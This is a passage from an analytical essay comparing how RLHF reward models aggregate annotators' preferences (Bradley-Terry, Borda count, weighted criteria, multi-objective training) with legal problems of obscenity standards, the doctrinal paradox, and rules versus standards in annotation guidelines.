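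With more than two replies, comparisons can produce a winner that most people would vote against. Suppose A is a blunt joke, B is a mild joke, and C is a polite refusal to joke about the brother. Sixty percent of the annotators rank them A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A because they would rather have no joke than the blunt one.

Most annotators prefer A to B, and most prefer A to C. But if annotators compare all three pairs equally often, B gets the highest Bradley–Terry score. With A's score set to 0, B's is 0.31 and C's is −1.24.

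| Comparison | Annotators who prefer the first | Bradley–Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 60% | 42% |
| A or C | 60% | 78% |
| B or C | 100% | 82% |

No three scores can reproduce the middle column. A beats B and C by the same margin, which implies that B and C are equally good, yet everyone prefers B to C. Training finds scores that predict each reply's total wins correctly. B wins 40% of its comparisons with A and all of its comparisons with C, for a total of 1.4. A wins 60% of both, for a total of 1.2, and C's total is 0.4. The scores follow the same order as the totals, so the reward model predicts that most annotators prefer B to A, when 60% of them prefer A.

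If the developer removes C, only the comparison between A and B is left, and A outscores B by 0.41, even though nobody has changed their mind about either joke. If the starting model is equally likely to write either joke and β, the penalty for drifting from that model, is 0.1, an ideal policy would write B about 21 times as often as A when the data includes C. Without C, it would write A about 58 times as often as B.

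The result also depends on how common refusals are. If the developer draws pairs at random from a pool of candidate replies, B outscores A when refusals make up more than a fifth of the pool, and A outscores B when they make up less. That proportion depends on the language model that wrote the candidates, not on what people think of the jokes. A few extra versions of the refusal could therefore change which joke scores higher. Voting theorists call near-identical candidates clones, and Halpern and colleagues point out that language models constantly produce them by paraphrasing the same answer.

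Some developers take a majority vote on each pair before they train the reward model. Halpern and colleagues say that many prominent projects have done this, and that it amounts to the Copeland rule, which ranks candidates by how many head-to-head contests they win. A wins two, B wins one and C wins none, so A comes first again. Whether the policy learns to write the blunt joke or the mild one therefore depends on a step that looks like routine data cleaning.

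There is a good case for B, because no annotator ranks it last, whereas 40% rank A last, and a toast has to work for a roomful of guests. Halpern and colleagues explain that scoring by total wins favours compromise replies over polarising ones. The usual complaint is that it also favours bland replies over distinctive ones. We can't tell from the rankings which description fits here, because they don't show whether the 40% hated the blunt joke or thought it only slightly worse than a refusal.

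### Hidden context and the Borda count

The example illustrates a general result. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study "hidden context", meaning anything that affects annotators' choices but isn't given to the reward model as input. The annotator's identity is hidden context, since developers usually pool everyone's choices anonymously. So are lapses of attention and, when a developer merges two datasets, the instructions each annotator was given.

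Their theorem states that one reply gets a higher Bradley–Terry score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda count. The Borda count is a voting rule, and a reply's count here is the chance that a randomly chosen annotator prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative.

Halpern and colleagues give a short proof that the scores that fit the data best rank replies in order of their total wins. At those scores, each reply's predicted total of wins equals its actual total, and a reply's predicted total rises with its score. They trace the underlying equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who found it before Bradley and Terry did.

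The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn evenly from all the replies, and a reward model that can give each reply any score. Real reward models don't meet these conditions, so they follow the Borda count only approximately. The theorem also covers only the order of the scores, but policy training depends on the gaps between them as well.

Borda count reflects how often people prefer a reply, but not how much they care. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the difference with an imaginary chatbot that advises school pupils on applying to university in the United States. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is financial aid for poorer students. The chatbot learns from their choices to mention the grant less. This saves most users a little time but deprives the others of information they need to afford university.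 If the developer averaged the benefit to each user instead, the chatbot would mention the grant.

In effect, each annotator contributes a reply's percentile in their own ranking, regardless of how much they value the reply. A joke that mildly annoys someone and a joke that deeply upsets them will count almost the same if few other replies fall between the two in that person's ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the theory in a simulation where some options had an equal chance of being worth double their usual value or nothing. The learned scores closely followed the Borda count and departed from the average value.

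The two methods rank replies in the same order if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every reply. This may be roughly true of annotators' careless mistakes, but it is unlikely to be true of offensiveness, because people differ far more over jokes about religion than over recipes.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always correctly rank options by average benefit from comparisons alone, however many it has. The necessary information is lost when the annotator answers, before anyone chooses a formula. A developer could avoid some of this loss by asking how strongly people feel. Anthropic did this in 2022, but then dropped most of that information. Giving more weight to strong feelings also gives more influence to the people with the most extreme views, which the researchers warn could be dangerous.

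Hidden context can matter in real data too. In a public Anthropic dataset, people judged which reply was more helpful in half of the comparisons and which was more harmless in the other half. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a standard reward model on each half and another on both together, without any record of which question each comparison answered. They tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The harmlessness model scored the harmful answer higher than a safe one for 3.7% of the prompts, the helpfulness model for 52.4%, and the combined model for 25.1%.

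Voting theorists have long known that Borda count also gives people a reason to lie. In the earlier example, annotators who want the blunt joke (A) can help it by pretending to prefer the refusal to the mild joke (B). If a third of them do this, B's total falls from 1.4 to 1.2, level with A's, and a few more would put A ahead. A paid crowdworker who sees a handful of pairs has little reason to lie and doesn't know how others are voting. The risk seems greater when a company learns from ratings by its users, who can organise.

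### A theorem about obscenity

The Supreme Court has never explained how jurors should combine the views of everyone in the community. Alan Miller's *The Problem of Obscenity* examines whether any method could work, even for a juror who knew everyone's opinion perfectly.

In his model, a standard is a division of works into obscene and acceptable ones. It covers every book, film and picture that anyone could ever make. People's reasons play no part, so two people who condemn the same works have the same standard. A person's standard can condemn any share of works short of all of them, and so can the community's. An aggregation rule takes everyone's standards and produces the community's, and Miller thinks it should satisfy four axioms:

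- Homogeneity: if everyone has the same standard, that is the community's standard.
- Responsiveness: if some people become more tolerant and nobody becomes less tolerant, the community doesn't condemn anything it used to accept.
- Anonymity: if two people swap standards, the community's standard stays the same.
- Neutrality: if everyone swaps their verdicts on two works, the community swaps its verdicts too.

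Majority rule fails even before the axioms apply, because it can condemn every work, which the model doesn't allow. Suppose the only works are jokes about work, family and politics, in equal numbers. Ann accepts only the jokes about work, Ben only those about family, and Cara only those about politics. Two of the three people condemn each joke, so majority rule condemns them all.

One repair is to use majority rule unless it would condemn everything, and in that case to condemn only what everybody condemns. In Ann's community this makes every joke acceptable, since each has one supporter. Suppose Ann then decides that she also likes puns about families. She and Ben now form a majority in favour of those puns, so majority rule applies again and the community condemns all the political jokes it used to accept. This violates responsiveness, because political jokes became unacceptable only as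 a result of Ann becoming more tolerant.

Miller considers other fixes, and each violates an axiom. A rule that let the President clear any work would violate anonymity. One that always cleared the Bible would violate neutrality, and one that never condemned anything would violate homogeneity. He proves that the only rule satisfying all four axioms is the unanimity rule, under which a work is obscene only if everyone thinks so.

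In Ann's world, the three kinds of joke differ only in who likes them, so a rule that treats people alike and jokes alike has to give all three the same verdict. It can't condemn them all, so it must accept them all, and one person's approval is therefore enough to protect a joke. People's tastes overlap more than this in most communities, but responsiveness means that a work's verdict never gets worse when more people tolerate it, so one person's approval is enough there too.

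The rest of the proof shows that the community must condemn whatever everyone condemns. Suppose people become more tolerant until each condemns only the works that everyone condemned at the start. They now share a standard, so by homogeneity the community has the same standard. By responsiveness, the community must also have condemned those works when its members were stricter.

Under the unanimity rule, a prosecutor would need everyone in the community to agree, including the defendant if he lived there. Convictions would be almost impossible, so this can't be what the Supreme Court meant. Miller shows that the result also holds if jurors apply separate standards for prurient interest and patent offensiveness, and he concludes that community standards "do not exist".

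### Testing the premises

The proof is valid, so the conclusion depends on the premises. One premise is that a community's standard derives entirely from its members' standards. Miller defends this by arguing that nobody can observe a community except through its members, and that a juror who could ignore them could reach any verdict. But he doesn't claim to prove it, and courts have partly moved away from it. American jurors now judge a work's value by what a reasonable person would think, and Canadian judges look for harm. Miller sees nothing wrong in principle with a test based on harm, but he thinks adopting one would completely change the Supreme Court's approach.

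His version of the premise is also narrow, because the rule can use only people's verdicts. If Ann mildly disliked political jokes and Cara was horrified by jokes about work, a rule that considered how strongly they felt, or their reasons, could treat the two kinds of joke differently.

The proof relies more heavily on the ban on condemning everything, which is also easier to doubt. Miller argues that free speech would mean nothing if a community could prohibit all expression. But American law already protects works with serious value and works that don't depict sexual conduct, whatever the community thinks of them, so a great deal would still be lawful even if a majority condemned everything else.

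Miller replies that people's standards cover all works, and that the legal protections are only a check on how juries apply them. He also says that an obscene work has to be much worse than average, and that not every work can be worse than average.

Neither reply seems strong enough. Every work that the law leaves unprotected could easily be worse than the average of all works. If standards cover all works, they also cover recipes and bus timetables, which everybody accepts, so in practice majority rule would never condemn everything. If everyone accepts a fixed core of works, majority rule satisfies all four axioms for the rest. Miller's theorem requires a rule that works for every imaginable community, including one where no work has majority support, but a court only needs a rule that works for real communities such as Memphis.

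Homogeneity is hard to reject, and responsiveness is nearly as hard. Anonymity suits the instruction to consider every adult, but it is less attractive for offensiveness because the people a joke is about may have a better claim to be heard than bystanders. Neutrality would stop the rule itself from giving special protection to art or politics. The proof also applies neutrality to whole groups of works of equal size, and it isn't clear how to measure the size of a group of possible films.

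So the theorem leaves open whether community standards can exist, but it shows that a court appealing to "the community" has to choose a rule for combining its members' views. Every rule except unanimity needs either a protected core of works or a departure from one of the axioms.

### What carries over to a reward model

The theorem doesn't apply to a Bradley–Terry score because the score only ranks replies. Without a cut-off, it can't reject every reply, and some reply always ranks first. When annotators compare all pairs equally often, the Borda count satisfies close variants of the four axioms. It preserves unanimous rankings, doesn't depend on who the annotators are, treats all replies alike, and never lowers a reply because an annotator has ranked it higher.

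Its weakness is that the order of two replies can depend on a third, as the refusal example showed. In his impossibility theorem, published in 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow showed roughly that no rule for ranking three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions, one of which forbids this dependence. Miller notes that his own axioms include no equivalent condition. His theorem concerns a different problem, so a developer worried about the refusal example would find the explanation in Arrow's.

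Miller's problem does arise when a developer needs a yes or no, such as whether to block a reply as too offensive. Majority rule can reject every candidate reply to a prompt, even though most people accept most of what a chatbot might write. Suppose a user asks for a joke about a religious festival, and the language model drafts one that teases believers, one that teases unbelievers, and one that teases shopkeepers. If three equal groups of annotators each accept only one joke, a different one for each group, a majority will reject every joke, and the user will get a refusal that perhaps nobody wanted.

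The developer could instead use a unanimity rule and block only what everyone rejects. All three jokes would then reach users, although each offends two thirds of the annotators. Or it could block whatever any group rejects, which would restore the part of the Hicklin test that let the most sensitive audience decide for everyone.

### Pools, scales and disagreement in practice

Ali and colleagues tested how much such choices affect a trained model. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate replies to prompts about gender. An uncensored language model had written the replies, so many were unpleasant. Participants rated on five-point scales how strongly they agreed that a reply was toxic, stereotyped, sensitive, helpful or emotionally aware. About three people rated each of 1,761 replies, and on a typical scale their ratings differed for 85% of the replies.

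Men rated the replies as less toxic than women did. Ali and colleagues describe the gap as 18%, but their appendix shows that this is a difference in odds. If half of women agreed that a reply was toxic, about 45% of men would. Political outlook, ethnicity and country made no significant difference to toxicity ratings. Ratings did differ on other scales, with conservatives rating replies as more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rating them as more emotionally aware than white participants did.

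The researchers then used direct preference optimisation to train seven fairly small open models on ratings from different groups. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, scored the models' responses for toxicity from 0 to 1. On average, models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower than models trained on men's.

The treatment of disagreement had a larger effect. The figures below show the change in toxicity compared with the original models.

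| What the researchers did with the ratings | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Kept every rating | −0.242 |
| Averaged the ratings of each reply | −0.229 |
| Took the most common rating | −0.158 |
| Took one rater's answer at random | −0.146 |
| Kept only replies on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information, because keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. But the methods also leave different amounts of data. Keeping every rating leaves 5,475 ratings, while keeping only unanimous replies leaves about 260. That could explain much of the gap between the top and bottom rows.

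The three middle rows make a fairer comparison, because each method leaves one rating per reply. Averaging reduced toxicity considerably more than majority voting. One likely reason is that three raters choosing among five options often give three different answers, and the researchers broke these ties at random. In those cases, majority voting amounted to using one rater's answer, which would also explain why it barely beat picking one rater.

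Averaging did about as well as keeping every rating, even though an average conceals disagreement, as the two toasts showed. The experiment is therefore better evidence for using the full range of people's ratings than for preserving the disagreement between them. Toxicity also fell more with finer scales, by 0.242 with five points, 0.225 with three and 0.198 with yes or no. However, the researchers made the shorter scales by merging the original ratings and left neutral answers out of the yes-or-no version, so part of that difference may also come from having less data.

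All these results rely on toxicity scores from a single model, GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with two human experts 85% of the time in a check of 50 replies. A lower toxicity score doesn't show that the trained models suited the people who had disagreed with the majority.

### More than one acceptable reply

People can also agree that several replies are fine, but a forced choice between two replies hides that agreement. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in Malaysia because the country's ethnic, religious and regional groups often approach a question differently. Even the date of independence has two defensible answers, 1957 for Malaya and 1963 for the larger country that also included Sabah and Sarawak. In a 2024 survey the paper cites, young Malaysians split 49% to 48% between keeping privileges for the groups known as Bumiputera and treating all races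 and religions equally, so a majority label on that question would depend on a single percentage point.

Their 20 participants judged three replies to each of 107 prompts, on subjects such as religion, language and work. Three participants judged each reply, and they could accept as many as they liked. For 85 of the prompts (79%), at least two replies had majority approval. A system that kept only the most popular reply would discard the other approved ones. For example, one prompt concerned the use of Malay in a private company. All three participants accepted a reply giving practical advice, and two also accepted a reply about the tension between national identity and business habits.

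The 79% figure can't show that participants agreed about which particular replies were acceptable. They accepted 65% of all the replies they saw, and if they had done so at random, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more replies with majority approval. Their written reasons are better evidence, because participants had to justify every verdict and the published examples are sensible. Individuals do often accept more than one reply, since they did so in 70% of their judgements.

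Chua and colleagues did not train a reward model, and the system they criticise is cruder than most. A Bradley–Terry model scores every reply, so a second acceptable reply can score just below the first. But the model can't represent the judgement that both are acceptable.

Chua and colleagues suggest that forced choices may partly create the agreement they seem to measure, because annotators have to pick a winner in every comparison. Recruiting a larger or more varied pool wouldn't solve this, since the new annotators would have to pick one too.

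## Several criteria in one number

An annotator who rejects the joke about the brother's weight may have considered how cruel it is, how funny it is and whether it suits a birthday. If she gives only an overall choice, she combines these judgements herself before anyone counts votes or averages ratings. If she rates each quality separately, the developer has to choose a formula to combine the ratings, usually a weighted sum.

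Under the Miller test in American law, a work is obscene only if it appeals to prurient interest, is patently offensive and lacks serious value. Strong findings on two of these criteria can't make up for the absence of the third, as they could if the criteria were added together.

### What judges may weigh

The argument for keeping the findings separate goes back to the U.S. Supreme Court's 1966 decision on *Fanny Hill*, in which Justice Brennan wrote that a book's social value "can neither be weighed against nor canceled by" its prurient appeal or offensiveness.

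Judges can weigh good against bad within one part of a legal test. In *Penthouse International, Ltd. v. Hinson McAuliffe*, a federal appeals court had to decide whether the January 1978 issues of *Playboy*, *Penthouse* and *Oui* were obscene. Judge Thornberry (1980) called the Miller test "conjunctive", meaning that a work must meet every part of it to be obscene. But the magazines mixed interviews and political articles with explicit letters and photographs, and the judges had to decide whether each issue had serious value as a whole. Judge Kravitch, who partly dissented, counted 24 patently offensive pages among the 219 in *Penthouse* and balanced its better articles against its worse ones. Judge Clark wondered whether one brilliant article on the arts should outweigh explicit pictures, and wanted to assess unrelated items separately. So good articles can make up for bad ones when a judge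 assesses a magazine's value, but a magazine with serious value doesn't need more of it to make up for being very offensive.

The threshold for each criterion still matters. A work needs more value to avoid being judged obscene under the Miller test than under the older Memoirs test. Thornberry cited a 1973 decision in which the same court had judged twelve magazines under both tests. All twelve were obscene under Miller, but six were not under Memoirs because they contained things like short stories of arguable merit.

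The prongs also differ in whose opinion counts. In *Pope v. Illinois* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court made a reasonable person the judge of value, and the majority added that a work can pass even if only a minority of the population sees serious value in it. Justice Stevens, dissenting, feared that jurors would assume the majority was the more reasonable side. Justice Blackmun thought the ruling prevented this by letting a minority view among reasonable people protect a work. A developer copying this structure could survey a community about the first two prongs but would need another method for the third. If the developer averaged the same people's ratings on all three, a book's unpopularity would count as evidence that it lacked serious value.

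### Why no weights will work

A rater could score works from 0 to 10 on prurience, offensiveness and lack of value, with higher scores counting towards obscenity. The rater would call a work obscene only if it scored at least 5 on all three.

| Work | Prurience | Offensiveness | Lack of value | Obscene? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A crude magazine | 6 | 6 | 6 | Yes |
| An explicit literary novel | 9 | 9 | 1 | No |
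| A tasteful but empty pin-up calendar | 9 | 1 | 9 | No |
| A pointless film that disgusts everyone and arouses nobody | 1 | 9 | 9 | No |

A simple total puts the works in the wrong order, since the magazine gets 18 and each of the others gets 19. Giving the prongs different weights can't fix this, whatever weights are chosen.

Call the weights a, b and c. None is negative and at least one is positive, so their sum, W, is positive. The magazine's weighted score is 6a + 6b + 6c, or 6W. The other scores are:

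- Novel: 9a + 9b + c
- Calendar: 9a + b + 9c
- Film: a + 9b + 9c

These add up to 19a + 19b + 19c, or 19W, so their average is 19W/3, about 6.33W. At least one of the three must score at least that high, which is above the magazine's 6W. So whatever the weights, at least one lawful work ranks above the obscene one, and any cut-off low enough to catch the magazine also catches a lawful work.

With a heavy weight on lack of value, for example, the novel drops below the magazine but the calendar and the film rise further above it. Unlike the Miller test, a weighted sum always lets a high score on one prong make up for a low score on another.

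A single number can still classify all four works correctly. If the score is the lowest of a work's three ratings, the magazine gets 6 and the others get 1. This works for every set of ratings, because the lowest is at least 5 exactly when all three are. So the problem here comes from adding the ratings, and a scalar reward could avoid it. Adding would also work if the developer first turned each rating into a yes or no and called a work obscene only when it got three yeses.

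The minimum has its own faults. It gives the novel, the calendar and the film the same score for different reasons, and a recipe rated 1 on everything would get that score too. It also requires a 5 to mean "just bad enough to count" on every scale. A developer would have to set those cut-offs deliberately, because comparisons between replies don't supply them.

### Three judges who agree to acquit

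A similar problem arises when several people apply several criteria. Here three judges consider one film, and each finds that it meets two prongs.

| | Prurient? | Patently offensive? | No serious value? | Obscene? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the court votes on each prong, the film meets all three and is obscene. If it votes on the verdict, the judges unanimously clear the film. This is an example of the doctrinal paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* calls the first method premise-based and the second conclusion-based. The usual textbook example has two conditions, and at least one judge finds both met, since any two majorities on the same panel share a member. Three majorities may have no member in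 common, so with three conditions the court can convict even when no judge would.

If Judge 1 gave the film the novel's ratings, Judge 2 the calendar's and Judge 3 the disgusting film's, the same arithmetic would give it an average of 6.33 on every prong. Even taking the minimum across prongs would then classify the film as obscene, because the judges' ratings were averaged first.

The judges in the magazine case published their findings prong by prong. Thornberry and Clark found that both *Penthouse* and *Oui* met all three prongs. Kravitch found that *Penthouse* met only the second and that *Oui* met the second and third. Because two of the three judges agreed on everything, both methods gave the same result. But Kravitch's view of *Oui* was the same as Judge 3's view of the film, so the methods would have conflicted if one of the other two judges had found that *Oui* failed only the second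 prong or only the third.

*The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox* (2021) says it is unclear whether the paradox matters much in practice. If three judges decided every criterion by tossing coins, the two methods would disagree about 8% of the time. With a large pool of annotators, the conflict could be either very common or very rare. If 60% of the pool say yes to each of three criteria, and each person's answers are independent of one another, only about 22% say yes to all three, so the methods will almost certainly disagree. If the same 60% say yes every time, the methods will agree. Real pools probably fall between these extremes, since people who find a joke offensive may well also find it worthless. A developer can check this only if it records who gave which answers.

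### Which votes a reward pipeline counts

Training on overall choices, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, is conclusion-based. Each contractor decided how much a rude phrase mattered in an otherwise helpful reply, and training then combined those decisions.

If the developer averages annotators' ratings on each attribute and then combines the averages, it uses the premise-based method. It might, for instance, block a joke only if the joke mocks someone's body, is likely to hurt and isn't witty. If three annotators disagreed in the same way as the judges above, the developer would block a joke that all three would have allowed.

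Some reward models learn different attributes from different datasets. ArmoRM, a public reward model, scores replies on 19 attributes learned this way, including coherence, truthfulness and safety. If nobody rated the same reply on all the attributes, there is no individual rater's verdict to compare with the combined score.

Neither method is always better. Suppose each prong has a right answer, and each of three judges gets each prong right 70% of the time, independently. If a work meets all three prongs, the panel finds it obscene about 48% of the time under the premise-based method and about 27% under the conclusion-based method. If a work meets only two, the panel wrongly finds it obscene about 13% of the time under the premise-based method and about 6% under the conclusion-based method. Voting on the prongs therefore catches more obscene works but also condemns more lawful ones. If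 the prongs have no right answer and the developer wants to respect people's verdicts, blocking a joke that nobody would block is hard to defend.

### Explanations of hate speech

A content moderator who explains why a post is hateful often has to mention a slur or spell out a stereotype. This makes the explanation look more offensive, but also makes it useful. In *HARM*, Vecchi, Britto and colleagues (2026) tested whether reward models' scores reflect that usefulness.

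They started with 30,899 social media posts that people had already labelled for offensiveness, targeted group and implied stereotype. Each of four language models explained every post three times, producing 370,788 explanations in total. For the basic explanation, the model was given only the post. For the labelled explanation, it was also given people's judgement of whether the post was offensive. For the detailed explanation, it was given all of this and the target and stereotype.

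The researchers asked crowdworkers to rank the explanations of 200 posts by faithfulness, and compared the rankings with scores from the reward models ArmoRM and URM. The figures below cover only the offensive posts.

| Comparison | People who preferred the first | ArmoRM scored the first higher | URM scored the first higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled or basic | 48% | 55% | 50% |
| Detailed or basic | 60% | 34% | 25% |
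| Detailed or labelled | 59% | 28% | 23% |

Telling the language model that a post was offensive made little difference to the scores, but the reward models usually gave an explanation a lower score once it described the stereotype.

One of the posts is a joke about painting a computer black, which relies on two stereotypes about Black people. ArmoRM gave the highest of the three scores, 0.1025, to the basic explanation, which missed the stereotypes and described the joke as a harmless remark by someone who doesn't understand computers. The labelled explanation, which incorrectly described the joke as an insult to people with technical knowledge, got 0.0795. The detailed explanation, which identified the stereotypes, got 0.0052.

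Length is another possible cause, since reward models often give longer text higher scores and three of the four language models wrote shorter detailed explanations than labelled ones. But all four wrote shorter labelled explanations than basic ones, and ArmoRM didn't give those lower scores. Both reward models also tended to give higher scores to explanations that a separate program rated as inoffensive. For detailed explanations, the correlation was 0.45 for ArmoRM and 0.37 for URM.

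In a further test, the researchers rewrote some detailed explanations by hand to remove the stereotypes, and ArmoRM's scores rose by 37% on average. That percentage is hard to interpret because the increases in the four published examples range from 24% to 1,762%, and the largest started from a score very close to zero. The direction is more informative than the size, since all four scores rose when the explanations became vaguer.

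Crowdworkers preferred detailed explanations only modestly. They ranked all three explanations in the order the researchers expected for just 21% of offensive posts, when random ranking would produce about 17%. The researchers discarded 257 of the 600 sets of rankings for poor quality. Even so, the crowdworkers differed from both reward models, which clearly tended to score detailed explanations lower.

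These explanations resemble the history teacher's handout. If such a text had value, Brennan would have ignored how offensive it looked. In the ArmoRM and URM scores, the offensive content seems to have counted against the value.

### Separate scores for helpfulness and harmlessness

A developer can train one reward model on comparisons of helpfulness and another on comparisons of harmlessness. This avoids the confusion that Siththaranjan and colleagues found when they mixed the two kinds of comparison. But the developer normally trains the policy on a single reward, so they usually choose a weight for each score and add the weighted scores together.

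Adding weighted scores can make a balanced reply impossible to choose. Suppose one toast scores 6 for wit and 6 for kindness, a cruel one scores 10 and 3, and a bland one scores 3 and 10, where higher is better. The cruel and bland toasts average 6.5 on each quality, so at least one of them beats the balanced toast whatever the weights. A reward equal to each toast's lower score would pick the balanced one, which most people would probably want at a birthday party. A user who asked for a merciless roast might reasonably prefer the cruel one.

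Different scales cause a separate problem, because a score that varies widely can outweigh one that varies little. *JudgePanel* (2026), which trains a language model to judge replies, handles this with a method called GDPO. GDPO takes several outputs for the same input and, for each reward, subtracts the group's average and divides by its standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. It then adds the resulting values using fixed weights.

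For example, four toasts might have wit scores of 2, 4, 6 and 8 and kindness scores of 1, 1, 0 and 0. The plain totals are 3, 5, 6 and 8, so the wittiest toast wins although it is unkind. After GDPO's adjustment, with equal weights, the totals are about −0.3, 0.6, −0.6 and 0.3, and the second toast wins. Kindness now affects which toast wins, but the method still lets one quality make up for another. It also scores each toast only relative to the others in its group. If every toast were cruel, the least cruel would still score above average for kindness, so the adjusted scores can't represent a fixed limit like the cut-off of 5.

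In *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) train a model directly on separate sets of comparisons, such as one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, using a version of direct preference optimisation. Training computes a gradient for each objective, which shows how to adjust the model to improve on it. The simplest way to combine the gradients is to take a weighted average, but the resulting step can improve one objective and damage the other even when a different step would improve both.

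For example, suppose a model has two adjustable settings. Raising the first by one unit improves helpfulness by 4 and worsens harmlessness by 2, while raising the second by one unit improves both by 1. Averaging the helpfulness and harmlessness gradients equally raises both settings by the same amount. Each one-unit increase in both settings improves helpfulness by 5 but worsens harmlessness by 1. Raising only the second setting would have improved both helpfulness and harmlessness.

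Chen and colleagues correct the average step towards whichever objective is doing worst, to try to find a step that helps both. This correction can favour an objective the user cares little about, so the method caps each objective's share of the correction at the weight the user gave it. In tests on summarisation and safety with several families of language models, they report that the method achieves better trade-offs than earlier ones.

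This improves how training proceeds more than where it ends up. Chen and colleagues prove that if training converges, it reaches a point where no small adjustment would improve every objective at once. They also prove that the gradient of the weighted sum is zero at this point, so plain weighted training could have stopped there too. Somebody still has to choose the weights, and so decide how much offence to accept for a given amount of help. Coyne points out that pooling everything into one reward doesn't avoid that decision, because pooling gives each kind of judgement an implicit weight.

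### Can a neural network learn the exceptions?

A reward model is a neural network, so it doesn't have to add up criteria. It can learn that offensive language counts against a joke but not against a history lesson. The Bradley–Terry formula allows this because it lets each reply have any score. If annotators consistently judged the explicit novel more acceptable than the crude magazine, a flexible enough model could learn to score the novel higher. The proof about weights therefore applies when a developer adds up separate ratings, but it doesn't limit a model trained on overall choices.

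Vecchi and colleagues combined ArmoRM's 19 attribute scores in several new ways and trained each version to prefer the detailed explanations of offensive posts. The simplest version used a new weighted sum. The others were small neural networks, including one that weighted the attributes differently depending on how offensive the content seemed. The table shows how often each version ranked a pair of explanations in the order the researchers intended.

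| Method | Offensive posts | Inoffensive posts |
|---|---|---|
| Original ArmoRM | 39% | 66% |
| New weighted sum | 74% | 76% |
| Small neural networks | 77% | 83–84% |

The neural networks did best, which supports the reply. But on offensive posts, new weights alone produced most of the improvement, so ArmoRM's main problem there seems to have been that it gave the wrong qualities too much weight for this task. Adding the scores together seems to have been a smaller problem. The accuracy figures measure agreement with the researchers' intended order, which the crowdworkers only partly shared.

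A network also may not learn a rule even if it can represent it. In most training pairs, the more offensive reply may also be the less valuable one. A work rated 7 on every prong is worse than one rated 2 on every prong, whether the model adds the ratings or takes the minimum. The two methods rank works differently only in unusual cases, such as the explicit novel, and if the training data contains few of them, training will do little to teach the model the exception. ArmoRM and URM are built on large neural networks, and they still marked down the detailed explanations.

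Standard tests may not reveal the gap. Vecchi and colleagues point out that the safety assessment in RewardBench, a widely used test of reward models, focuses heavily on whether they favour refusing harmful requests. The successor's safety assessment leaves out debatable categories. A reward model could do well on both and still prefer an explanation that never mentions the stereotype.

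## Annotation guidelines as rules and as standards

How an annotator weighs wit against cruelty depends partly on her guidelines. A developer could tell her to reject every joke that mentions a person's weight. Lawyers would call this a rule, because its author has fixed in advance what counts, leaving her almost nothing to decide. If the developer instead told her to reject gratuitously offensive jokes, lawyers would call that a standard, because she must decide which jokes are gratuitously offensive. A standard gives an annotator more discretion, but she usually has some under a rule too.

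### When to decide what counts

The legal economist Louis Kaplow argued in 1992 that rules and standards differ mainly in timing. A legislature that sets a speed limit decides how fast is too fast before anyone drives. If it only bans driving at an unreasonable speed, a court has to decide afterwards. Writing a rule therefore takes more work than writing a standard, but applying it takes less, because nobody has to work out a new answer in every case. Kaplow concluded that rules are most worth writing when similar cases come up often.

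Annotators judge similar cases all day, which seems to favour rules. Suppose a detailed rule about jokes takes 200 hours to research and write, and saves 20 seconds on each comparison it covers. It must cover more than 36,000 comparisons to save time overall. A large project collects far more comparisons than that, but only a few may involve jokes that could offend anyone, and annotators may lose the 20 seconds looking things up in a long rulebook.

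Rules also give people advance notice of what they may do, which Brennan thought booksellers lacked. This notice is of little use to a policy in training, which usually receives scores without the guidelines. It would help users and critics more, but only if the developer publishes the rule.

Frederick Schauer, the legal scholar who revisited Hart's rule about vehicles in the park, stressed the errors that rules produce. A rule is a generalisation that never exactly matches its purpose. A restaurant might ban dogs to keep the room quiet. The rule is over-inclusive because it excludes quiet dogs, and under-inclusive because it admits a man shouting into his phone. Schauer didn't think such errors made rules irrational. If waiters can ignore the ban whenever a dog seems quiet, the restaurant has a standard, which depends on their judgement. A restaurant that doesn't trust that judgement may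 prefer the rule despite its errors.

### Two toasts, judged twice

Here is one guideline on offensive jokes, written both ways:

- Rule: reject a joke if it mentions anyone's weight, race, religion, sex, sexuality or disability.
- Standard: reject a joke if it is gratuitously offensive.

In the first toast, the speaker's brother has lost forty kilos, is proud of it and has asked for a joke about it. The speaker says that he has lost forty kilos and all her best material. The rule excludes this joke, although it would please the brother and probably everyone else. Under the standard, an annotator can accept the joke only if she knows that the brother had asked for it. If she sees only the text, she may imagine a brother who would be mortified.

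In the second toast, the speaker says that the caterers brought food for sixty guests, which should feed thirty now that her brother has arrived. The joke never mentions weight, so an annotator who reads the rule literally has to accept it. Under the standard, the annotator can reject it as a petty insult, though a colleague whose family teases each other may see nothing wrong with it.

The developer could repair the rule by adding "unless the person asked for it" and changing "mentions" to "mentions or hints at". But annotators usually see only an isolated reply, so they often can't tell what the person asked for, and they will disagree about what counts as a hint. Each repair gives annotators back some of the discretion that the rule removed. The original rule has the advantage that annotators can apply it to the reply alone.

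Rules and standards also affect the reward score differently. Suppose annotators compare the joke about the lost forty kilos with a dull but safe alternative. Under the rule, 95% pick the alternative, and the Bradley–Terry model scores it 2.9 higher. Under the standard, 60% pick it, and the gap is 0.4. The annotators following the rule may have agreed only that the joke mentions weight, but the larger gap makes it look as if they strongly agreed that it is bad.

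### Can an annotator with discretion be wrong?

Hart thought that the open texture of legal language leaves judges with discretion. When a case falls outside a rule's settled core, existing law doesn't determine the answer, so the judge has to choose and, to that extent, makes new law.

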